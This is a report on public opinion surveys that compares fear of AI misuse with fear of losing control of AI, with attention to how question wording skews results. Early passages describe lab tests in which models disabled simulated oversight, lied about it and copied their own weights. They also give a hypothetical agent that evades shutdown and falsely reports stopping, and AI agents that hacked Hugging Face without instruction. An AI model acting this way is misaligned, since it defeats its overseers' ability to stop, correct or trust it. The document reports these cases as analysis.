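# Public fear of AI misuse and of losing control of AI: how the two compare and who voices each

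## What do misuse and loss of control mean?

People have two main fears about artificial intelligence (AI): that other people will misuse it, and that AI systems will themselves do harm that nobody can stop. The same person can have both fears. Pollsters, researchers and politicians also tend to use the same phrase for different dangers, so any comparison of the two fears must first define its terms.

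A fraudster can take a few seconds of a young man's voice from a video, clone it with software and phone his mother, who hears her son say that he has had an accident and needs money within the hour. Crimes like this already happen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one experiment it cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has good figures on how common the fraud is, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet.

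Misuse is harm that people do by deliberately using AI to hurt, deceive, rob or oppress others. The cloning case is an example, since the software did exactly what its user wanted. The term "bad actors" covers criminals, terrorists and hostile states, as well as governments and companies that abuse their power. Accidents and clumsy use don't count as misuse.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision, does something odd, and its operator orders it to stop. Stopping would leave the task unfinished, so the agent disables the software that monitors it, copies itself to another server and reports that it has shut down. Parts of this have happened in laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues describe some in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and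 then made false statements about what they had done. Researchers showed one model what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to a new server. Telling a model to achieve a goal "at all costs" nearly invites this behaviour, so these tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Official definitions differ over how hard it must be to regain control. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, defines the term fairly loosely. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter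 definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An agent that ignores three stop commands and obeys the fourth would arguably meet the UN definition but fall far short of the stricter one.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers or users intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The agent in the story needs all three. For instance, it could not copy itself without access to a second server.

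Systemic risk is the risk of harm from AI's wide adoption, without anyone intending harm or any system escaping human control. The usual examples are mass job loss and growing dependence on machines. In one study, clinicians used AI to help them find tumours, and after several months their ability to find tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. The boundary with loss of control is slightly unclear, because researchers also speak of "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they are no longer in charge. That is classed here as systemic risk. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the term could cover a terrorist's use of such a model, which this report treats as misuse.

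Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. The term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause, so it can apply to both misuse and loss of control. Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen could in principle end humanity, and so could an AI system that escaped human control. Bengio mentioned both causes in July 2026, when he said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

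Misuse and loss of control can also cause small-scale harm. A scammer with a cloned voice may take one family's savings, and an agent that keeps deleting files for a minute after its user tells it to stop is mostly a nuisance. Experts disagree sharply about whether loss of control could lead to human extinction. Some find it plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. A poll question about whether AI could wipe out humanity measures fear of extinction from any cause, so a respondent who says yes may be thinking of a bioterrorist using AI rather than a system that humans can't control.

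### Where the categories come from

By early 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk sorted it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories and added a third. They defined misuse as people using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case. They defined an accident as harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes.

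Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the point with a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. "Accident" is a poor description of a crash with these causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed a structural perspective, which asks how technology shapes people's incentives and how incentives shape the technology. It assumes that in many situations the danger would stay about the same even if any one person behaved better. The structural risks they described include job loss,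 monopoly, the erosion of privacy and the possibility that AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors divided catastrophic AI risks into four categories: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. AI races correspond to the earlier structural category. The larger change is that the list splits accidents into organizational risks, such as a laboratory with poor safety habits, and rogue AIs, which pursue goals their makers never gave them. Earlier writers could call both accidents, although a safety inspector might be able to fix the first and not know how to address the second.

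The latest *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, has gone back to three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is a subheading of malfunctions, alongside "reliability challenges" such as invented facts and faulty code. Bengio and colleagues concede that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

A chatbot that invents facts differs in one important way from an agent that evades shutdown. The UN panel's September 2026 brief explains the difference in a passage that appears in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Developers can often reduce ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent, but more competence can make things worse if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. So a person who tells a pollster that AI "gets things wrong"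 has voiced a fear about reliability, and counting that answer as fear of losing control would be a mistake.

### Three cases that fit badly

The pollster's labels for the cases below are guesses based on how questionnaires work, because none of the sources above covers how a pollster would classify these cases. A pollster has only a few words to name a danger and cannot ask respondents how they think it would come about.

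**Autonomous weapons** choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A pollster would probably write "AI weapons" or "military use of AI", and whoever summarised the results would count the item as misuse because people in armies use weapons deliberately. Some respondents will have pictured a machine that turns on its own side, but nobody could tell this from their answers.

To classify a harm, a researcher would ask what went wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss armed drones under misuse, as a new sort of improvised bomb. They discuss autonomy in military systems both as an accident risk and as a product of competition. On competition, they quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would adopt such systems only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. A general who orders a drone to fire on protesters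 is misusing it. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has malfunctioned, and this becomes loss of control only if the operators try to call the drone off and cannot. If two armies both distrust such weapons but buy them anyway, the problem is structural.

**A company or government that uses AI to seize power** is misusing it by the definition above. Suppose a ruling party uses AI to track its critics and to replace the police officers who might have refused an order. The system obeys its owners, who use it to oppress others. If a pollster covered this case, they would probably call it misuse too, perhaps with the phrase "governments misusing AI". But the citizens of that country have lost control of something, and many of them might say yes to a question about "losing control" with this in mind.

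Researchers' own categories don't separate every case. Bengio and colleagues note, in their chapter on loss of control, that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. That would be both misuse and loss of control. A company might also come to dominate without planning to, because AI favours big firms, which is the monopoly that Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. These cases differ in whether somebody intended the outcome and whether anybody could still reverse it, and a one-line survey question can't capture either distinction.

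In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the episode as a real-world warning of one possible route to loss of control. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states, "No human directed the individual steps." A pollster would very likely file the break-in under "cyberattacks" or "hacking", which most people would read as something criminals do, so it would count as misuse even though no criminal took part.

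Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that reading. They argue that the panel has presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. The panel also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, so the two sides are closer on the facts than their labels suggest, but they disagree about which cause the label should name.

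The break-in seems to have been a near miss for loss of control, made possible by careless safeguards. By the definitions here it was not misuse, because nobody set out to harm Hugging Face, and negligence is different from malice. It was also not loss of control in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because people stopped it. The safety report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control does little to settle the matter, because it rests on evidence from before December 2025, months before the break-in.

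Public figures add to the muddle, since Elon Musk and Bill Gates each sort the dangers in their own way.

### How surveys measure worry

Surveys measure these fears in three ways, and the same person could give a different impression under each. The first is to ask people to rate several dangers one by one. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) did this in May 2024, asking 1,330 US adults how "concerned or worried" they were about each of eight possible outcomes of AI. The sample was matched to the census but not drawn at random. Suppose someone answers "very concerned" about both misuse and loss of control. Her ratings show that she fears both strongly, but not which she fears more. The second way is to ask people to choose the biggest danger from a list. If she picks misuse, the results leave out her fear of losing control, along with any worry that wasn't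 listed. Both of these are closed questions, which have fixed answers. The third way is to ask an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words. This measures salience, or how readily a worry comes to mind without prompting. If she writes "my job", that doesn't mean she is relaxed about misuse or loss of control.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review that draws mainly on North American and European surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how a question frames its subject, whom the pollster samples and when. The wording and order of questions can also change the answers. Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, but researchers still have to sort the replies, and an answer such as "AI taking over" could fit almost any category.

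## Which danger do people rate higher when asked about both?

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. The most direct evidence is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,051 US adults that YouGov conducted for the broadcaster on 16–18 September 2026.

The two items are unusually easy to compare fairly because they describe the same technology and the same result, harm to people, and differ only in who causes it. The margin of error was ±2.5 points, so a gap of a point or two would mean little, but CBS News's phrase "even more" suggests a larger one.

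Both groups are majorities, so they must overlap. If 55% of adults feared one danger and 65% feared the other (invented figures), at least 20% would fear both. The difference between the two results comes entirely from people who worry about only one danger, and more of them worry about misuse than about losing control.

If the timing of YouGov's poll raised either fear, it was probably the fear of AI acting alone. YouGov interviewed people at the end of the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so anyone who had followed the news had a real example of AI doing damage without instructions. Respondents still rated misuse higher, though it is unclear how many had heard of the break-in.

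However, "harm" could mean anything from a stolen pension to a war, and respondents had to decide for themselves which to imagine. Someone who knows that criminals already clone voices has good reason to worry about misuse, even if she thinks an AI system acting on its own would do far more damage. The CBS News result therefore shows which worry is more common, but not which outcome people would consider worse.

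### Sixteen concerns, rated one by one

A smaller study gives more detail about which kinds of misuse people have in mind. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology studies and tools for better reasoning, had 403 people in the United States rate 16 common concerns about AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). Participants saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples.

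The table lists the concerns in order of average rating. The right-hand column classifies them by the definitions in the previous section, which Clearer Thinking did not use.

| Rank | Concern | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Mostly misuse |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | Systemic risk |
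| 5 | Concentration of power | Misuse or systemic risk |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons ("slaughterbots") | Misuse or loss of control |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Systemic risk |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Misuse if deliberate |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Other |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Reliability |
| 11 | Inequality | Systemic risk |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Petty misuse |
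| 13 | Superintelligence | Loss of control or misuse |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Other |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Systemic risk |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | Other |

Three kinds of misuse lead the list, and the two items about AI gaining control come seventh and thirteenth. Neither of those two items quite describes loss of control, so the ranking doesn't show that people fear misuse much more than loss of control.

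Ceding control is defined as AI running more and more functions of society, leaving humans with less say. The longer description gives advertising and the choice of videos on TikTok as examples. This is the "passive" loss of control classed earlier as systemic risk.

The superintelligence item comes closer to describing loss of control. It concerns an AI that far surpasses human abilities in every field and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". But the longer description starts with a scenario in which one person controls such a system and, through it, the world, which would be misuse. It then raises the question of whether anyone could control the system at all. A participant who gave this item a 4 could have been afraid of misuse or of loss of control. The list has no item for an AI system that harms people and resists being stopped.

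Students handing in essays written by AI came twelfth, just one place above superintelligence. This is misuse, though a minor kind, because the student is deliberately using AI to deceive. Being caused by people therefore doesn't seem to be enough to put a danger near the top. The top three dangers also involve serious harm: voters misled by fake videos, families robbed, and whole populations under surveillance.

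Travis M. gives each average a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95% of repeated studies with new samples. When the ranges for two items are well apart, chance in choosing participants is unlikely to explain the difference. Only job loss, in fourth place, has a range that overlaps with any of the top three. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control therefore rank clearly above everything from fifth place down, including both items about AI gaining control.

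The rankings in the middle of the table are much less certain, because many neighbouring items have overlapping ranges. Ceding control came seventh among these 403 people, but it could easily have come fifth or ninth in another sample. The one-place gap between autonomous weapons and ceding control therefore doesn't show that people fear weapons more.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that two items are equal, however. The same people rated all 16 concerns, and those who rated one concern high tended to rate the others high too (the average correlation was 0.48). Much of the variation comes from some participants being more worried in general. Comparing each person's two ratings cancels this out, which makes differences between items easier to detect.

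A little algebra shows by how much. If two items have the same standard deviation *s* and their correlation is *r*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With *r* at 0.48, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.02 times *s*/√*n*, almost the same as the standard error of a single average. A direct comparison would therefore find a significant difference when two averages are about one confidence-interval half-width apart, but their intervals stop overlapping only at two half-widths. So some items with overlapping intervals probably do differ. But 16 items make 120 possible pairs, and if all the concerns were equal, about six pairs would still look different by chance. The safe conclusion is that serious misuse ranks at the top and the items about losing control of AI fall within a broad middle group.

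Participants were also concerned about the items in the middle group. Every item except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", even at the bottom of its range. That includes superintelligence, which ranked thirteenth.

Clearer Thinking recruited its participants through Positly, its own online platform, and people who sign up to answer online questionnaires may differ from the rest of the country. About 74% reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. Ten of the 403 called themselves experts, including four who chose "world class", which is a reason to be careful with what participants report about themselves. The ranking agrees with the larger CBS News poll on the main point, and that agreement matters more than the exact order.

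### Polls with less direct questions

Larger polls have included questions that seem to be about misuse and loss of control, and misuse usually ranks higher in these too. But the questions often measure something else.

Reuters and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 4,446 US adults on 13–18 August 2025. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 77% worried about "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals", 67% feared that AI would have "uncontrollable consequences", and 58% feared that it could put the future of humankind at risk. The Reuters story, as carried by BusinessWorld, led with permanent job loss, which concerned 71%.

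A gap of ten points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. But consequences can be uncontrollable even when the AI does what its users want. For example, a party's supporters might flood an election with fake videos faster than anyone can spread the truth. A respondent who had this in mind would count towards the 67%, although she fears misuse. Mass unemployment could also be described as an uncontrollable consequence.

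So the 67% doesn't measure how many Americans fear an AI that nobody can stop. But few people feel relaxed about where the technology is heading, since only 14% were not afraid of uncontrollable consequences. The remaining 19% were unsure or gave no answer.

A different problem with the item on political chaos is that it attributes the chaos to America's rivals, whom many Americans already distrust. Someone with no view on what AI can do can still worry about it because of what they think of Russia or China, so answers to this item are only partly about AI.

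Other polls that name foreign governments also get very high figures. In polling by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology and national security think tank, nearly nine in ten US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that 43% thought it very likely. The caption to a CBS News video about the broadcaster's own polling, *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, says a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

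If the phrase "people who use AI to harm others" makes many respondents think of hostile states, misuse may rate higher than loss of control partly because of a fear of foreign enemies that long predates AI. A pollster could measure this effect by asking half the sample about misuse by foreign governments and the other half about misuse by fellow Americans.

ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about risks rather than worries. They surveyed 2,545 US adults on 9–13 October 2026 through Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, which recruits its members at random. Hacking ranked highest in ABC's account of the results, which appears on The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Some 73% of adults saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", compared with 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI and 33% for human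 extinction.

It is risky to count the 73% figure for hacking as fear of either misuse or losing control, because the phrase describes AI doing the hacking and doesn't mention a human. Before the summer of 2026, most respondents would probably have assumed that a criminal was using the AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, some may well have meant an AI acting alone. Nobody can say how the 73% divides between the two readings.

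ABC's account of the poll includes no item on AI escaping human control. The closest is the 62% figure on decisions, but that concerns dependence, such as being unable to plan a journey or write a letter without asking a machine, so it belongs with systemic risk. Extinction can't stand in for loss of control either, because misuse could also cause it. The poll therefore doesn't show which of the two fears is greater, although its headline figure appears to.

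### Are the items comparable?

People may rate scams above superintelligence because scams worry them more, or because the question made scams easier to picture. The wording of the Clearer Thinking items gives some reason to suspect the second. The definition of scams mentions text messages from someone pretending to be a person and uses the phrase "the voice of someone you know". Participants may have a relative who has experienced such a scam, but the definition of superintelligence begins with the words "The hypothetical scenario", which mark it as something that hasn't happened.

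Clearer Thinking's experiment with longer descriptions provides limited evidence on whether vivid detail raises concern. Participants who read the long versions gave ratings that averaged 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. takes this as reassurance that giving people more detail is unlikely to distort the results of studies of AI concern by much.

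With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The median participant had an average rating of 2.63, and a quarter scored no higher than 2. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated effect of 0.14 points has a margin of error of about 0.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points. An effect near 0.3 could matter for a ranking in which many adjacent items have similar scores.

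The other reason is that the experiment made all 16 items longer and more vivid at the same time. The scam item gained a story about a parent and a cloned child's voice, and the superintelligence item gained a billion cooperating AIs and the possible end of life on Earth. Comparing overall averages shows whether detail raises concern in general, but not whether superintelligence would overtake scams if only superintelligence had the vivid description, or if an actual case had been in the news that week. To test that, researchers would have to vary the detail of each item separately.

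Even if the questions about both dangers were worded identically, the answers would be hard to compare. Dreksler and colleagues point out that questions about concern seldom make clear whether respondents are rating how concerned they are given how likely they think the danger is, or how concerned they would be if it happened. Suppose a man is almost certain that someone will try to defraud his parents with a cloned voice, and thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI takeover. Asked how concerned he is, he may well give fraud a 4 and takeover a 2, but he might choose takeover if asked which he would pay more to prevent. A poll that asked only the first question would report that he puts misuse first.

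The same difficulty affects polls about the gravest outcomes. In August 2025, 58% of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that they feared AI could put humankind's future at risk. In October 2026, only 33% told ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. These figures don't show that fear fell, because the questions differed. People who think the danger is real but remote can agree that AI "could" put humankind's future at risk, but many of them wouldn't call the risk high. The future of humankind can also go badly without extinction. Gallup's figure on foreign attacks likewise fell from nearly nine in ten to 43% when it included only those who thought an attack very likely.

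This matters for the comparison because most people see the worst forms of loss of control as terrible but uncertain, and such dangers get lower ratings when a pollster sets a high bar for likelihood. AI fraud, by contrast, is very likely but usually limited in scale. So the choice between asking "are you worried about" and "is there a high risk of" can change the gap between the two fears, and perhaps which ranks higher.

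Dreksler and colleagues add that most questions don't specify whether people should answer for themselves or for society. In the Clearer Thinking study, before seeing the list of dangers, 55% of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Scams, the most personal item near the top of the list, still came second, even though greater concern for society might be expected to favor dangers that would affect everybody at once, such as superintelligence.

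A fairer test would compare dangers of similar severity, and the Clearer Thinking list allows one rough comparison, between authoritarian control and superintelligence. Authoritarian control, in which regimes watch everyone and crush dissent, is misuse on a huge scale, and few Americans have lived under it. It still came third, clearly above superintelligence, which suggests that small, familiar offences like fraud don't fully explain why people rate misuse higher.

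The match is imperfect because surveillance by AI already exists. The longer description mentions a man in China who was arrested after facial recognition picked him out of a stadium crowd. Concentration of power is arguably a closer match, since it too lies mostly in the future. It came fifth, where the ranges in the table begin to overlap, so people seem to rate misuse less far above loss of control when the misuse is more speculative. One item in one small study is weak evidence for this, but it is what we would expect if people were responding partly to how real a danger seems.

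These results don't include the comparison that would settle most of this question, between a bioweapon that terrorists made with AI and a takeover by AI itself. Both dangers could kill enormous numbers of people and neither has happened, but only the first involves people who intend harm. A pollster could ask half of a sample how worried they are that terrorists will use AI to create a disease that kills a million people in the next ten years, and ask the other half about an AI system that kills a million people in the same period because its operators can't shut it down. Since the deaths and dates are the same, any difference in worry would have to come from the cause or from how likely people think each cause is. A second question about likelihood could separate those two explanations.

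More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself, and the CBS News pair of questions suggests that unequal wording isn't the only reason. Nobody has yet asked Americans whether they would still rank misuse first if both dangers were catastrophic.

### Outside the United States

A UK government survey found the opposite order. In August and September 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked UK adults to choose up to three greatest risks from a list of nine risks from AI. Dreksler and colleagues report that 34% chose humans losing control of AI, while 23% chose the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism. Loss of control ranked third, after job losses (45%) and the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35%).

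The 11-point lead for loss of control could come from the format of the question rather than a real difference between the two countries. People who fear misuse had to divide their choices between at least two items, because misinformation was listed separately from cybercrime and terrorism, and each got 23%. The share who chose at least one of the two could be anywhere from 23%, if the same people chose both, to 46%, if nobody did. Loss of control, at 34%, falls near the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the published percentages whether more Britons chose some form of misuse or loss of control.

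The three-choice limit also leaves out any fourth fear, however strong, whereas participants in the Clearer Thinking study could give every concern the highest rating. The British question asked for the "greatest" risks, which may have led people to think about how bad each outcome would be. That would make them more likely to choose loss of control, for the reasons given above.

Another survey from the same autumn suggests the opposite. Researchers at the Policy, Elections, and Representation Lab and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society asked people in 21 countries about AI in October and November 2023. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the leading worries in both Britain and the United States were the misuse of AI for nefarious purposes, its impact on jobs, violations of privacy and the dehumanisation of services. The survey listed misuse as one broad item instead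 of splitting it into crime and misinformation. The question was also about "the next few years", which favours dangers that have already arrived.

Britons and Americans also give similar answers when asked the same question. In 2023 the research company Public First asked people in both countries to choose the greatest risks of advanced AI from seven options. Rising unemployment came first in both (49% in Britain and 44% in the United States), and more dangerous military robots came second (39% and 34%). The two countries differed by no more than three points on economic inequality and on electricity use. Military robots are an ambiguous item, as the previous section explained, so these figures don't show which fear is greater, but they make it less likely that the two publics have opposite priorities. The reversed order in the British government survey is probably due more to its list of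 options than to a difference between Britons and Americans, although confirming that would require asking the same pair of questions in both countries.

There is less evidence from other countries. Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for its AI Monitor in 2026, but its summary, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, covers disinformation and jobs and has no result on AI escaping control. Majorities of Americans were pessimistic about AI's impact on disinformation and jobs, more so than people in most of the other countries. Canada, Australia and Britain resembled the United States in being more nervous about AI and less excited. So even if Britons rank the two dangers in the same order as Americans, that would be little evidence of how people rank them in India or China, where, as Dreksler and colleagues note, people are often more positive about the technology.

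Researchers have rarely asked the public about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans at almost any mental task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found the topic nearly absent from the empirical work. The largest group of studies dealt with AI in general, without saying what kind. Others looked at particular settings, such as hospitals, schools and the police, or at products such as self-driving cars. Researchers studying whether patients trust an AI diagnosis have no reason to ask them about losing control of AI.

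The studies are also concentrated in a few countries. Of those in the same review, 28.3% covered the United States, 9.6% Germany, 9.2% the United Kingdom and 8.4% China. About one in ten compared several countries. Biały and colleagues finished collecting studies in March 2025, before the CBS News and Reuters polls, so pollsters may have begun to fill the gap.

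## How do both fears rank against worries about jobs and daily life?

In every survey described so far, the pollster named a danger and respondents reacted to it. Their answers don't show how often people think about misuse or loss of control unprompted, or whether they think about either as much as they think about losing a job.

People can rate a danger as very serious and still seldom mention it unprompted. Suppose 1,000 people all consider the same ten dangers very serious. If a pollster asks about each danger separately, 100% will call it very serious. If the pollster instead asks for their one main worry, and the answers happen to spread evenly, each danger gets 10%, even though no one's views have changed.

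Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about cyberattacks using AI, and 58% were very or extremely concerned. A few weeks earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) had asked people who thought AI's risks were high to explain why in their own words. Only 11% mentioned people using AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking. The questions differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably exists because only Verasight named the danger.

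People's answers aren't spread evenly across dangers, because some come to mind more easily than others. People tend to write about what has happened to them lately or what they can explain in a few words. Fraud comes to mind easily because so many people encounter it, as the title of AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* suggests, though many of those attempts will have involved no AI. Almost nobody has experienced a loss of control of AI, but most people have seen it in films, which also makes it easier to think of.

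### Worries in people's own words

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey behind Pew's 11%. On 9–15 June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Some 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked 1,515 of them, about half, for "the main reason" they gave that rating. It then sorted the replies into categories, and a reply could go into more than one.

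The largest group, 27%, worried about AI weakening human abilities and connections. Most of them thought AI makes us dependent, lazy or less able to think, and only 2% of all those asked mentioned the loss of social connection. Damage to the accuracy of information worried 18%, human control of AI 17%, the use of AI for bad purposes 11%, and job loss 9%. The remaining responses included 16% who wrote nothing.

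Fear of losing control of AI came six points ahead of fear of misuse, the reverse of the order in the American ratings. The margin of error for this comparison is roughly three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the way Pew sorted the answers explains it better.

Pew's control category combines "AI taking over" (9%) with "no control over AI" (8%). Kennedy and colleagues illustrated it with an answer from a man in his sixties who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI. Nothing he wrote implies a machine that resists being switched off. The words "taking over" also appeared in the category for human abilities, where a teacher wrote that AI was taking over traits such as curiosity and creativity.

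The misuse figure, meanwhile, leaves out some relevant answers. Pew counted deepfakes under the accuracy of information, among the 11% of people who said it was getting hard to tell what is real. Another 6% said that AI promotes misinformation. Some people in these two groups must have been thinking of deliberate deception. If all of them were, and no answer was counted twice, misuse would rise to 28%. Loss of control would fall to 9% if it included only "AI taking over". The published categories therefore don't show which fear came up more often.

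Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts similar answers into finer categories. Civiqs, an online polling company, asked members of its US panel, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It analysed 4,565 replies collected from late April to late August 2025, leaving out the few people who were unsure or thought AI was safe. AI first assigned each reply to one category, based on the concern it expressed most strongly, and staff reviewed the results.

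Mistakes and false information came first (21%), followed by malicious use by bad actors (14%), a lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence on AI (11%) and job loss (9%). Deepfakes and identity fraud got 8%, as did AI becoming autonomous, a category in which many people mentioned the *Terminator* films.

In the Civiqs poll, misuse leads loss of control by 14% to 8%, or by 22% to 8% if deepfakes count as misuse. The 12% who mentioned control and regulation were mostly complaining about people. One asked who was monitoring the experts who write the code, and another thought companies were chasing profit too fast to build in safety. If Civiqs had grouped these answers with the ones about autonomous AI, as Pew did, the combined category would have reached 20%, six points ahead of malicious use, the same lead Pew found. The Pew and Civiqs answers look much alike, and the order of the two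 fears depends largely on whether "nobody is regulating this" counts as a fear of losing control. It doesn't under the definitions used here, because a badly regulated system may still obey its owner.

The order of the questions is another reason to be careful with the Pew results. Before the open-ended question, Pew Research Center asked people how concerned they were that AI would worsen people's ability to do things on their own, whether they could tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, and how much control they had over the use of AI in their lives. Those subjects match the three largest categories of answers to the open-ended question. None of the earlier questions about AI mentioned crime or jobs. The answers were therefore only partly unprompted, and fewer people may have mentioned misuse and job loss as a result.

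The word "unsafe" in the Civiqs question may partly explain why only 9% wrote about jobs. People would naturally use it for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or for a fraudster's tool, but few would use it for a technology that makes accountants redundant. In 2026, by contrast, 79% of Americans told Gallup they expected AI to reduce jobs. The open answers are also from mid-2025, and Gallup found that concern about jobs had risen since then, so the same question might get more answers about work today.

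YouGov ran longer interviews in April 2026, using an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Participants raised misuse, long-term existential risk, work, privacy and the need to keep humans in charge, and they also talked a good deal about AI's everyday usefulness. Because they had opted in to chatting with an AI, the results don't show how common any of these worries is among Americans.

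The theme labels are ambiguous in some of the same ways. YouGov's existential risk theme covers AI escaping human control and also AI being "weaponized", which would be misuse. In its sample quotation for the misuse theme, a woman tells companies to protect children and not to give deceptive answers, so she seems worried about what the chatbot itself might tell a child.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives some support to the order in the Civiqs results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries in December 2025. Malicious use came up in 13.0% of interviews and existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable AI, in 6.7%. Both were well behind unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%). The participants already used Claude and chose to be interviewed, so their answers can't be generalized to the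 public.

### Worries picked from a list

People shown a list of dangers can pick ones they wouldn't have thought of, and far more of them report worrying about job loss when it is listed. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged each one that personally concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) 56%, and misinformation 52%.

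Job loss was the top worry in every state and among both Democrats and Republicans. Cognitive dependency seems to be mainly a worry about the future, or about other people. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries, although neither reached 50%. Rogue AI came last. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* puts it at 27% and describes the item as a rogue AI destroying civilisation. That is much more extreme than the unspecified harm that worried a majority in the CBS News poll, and a respondent could easily fear lesser harms from AI without believing that it will end civilisation.

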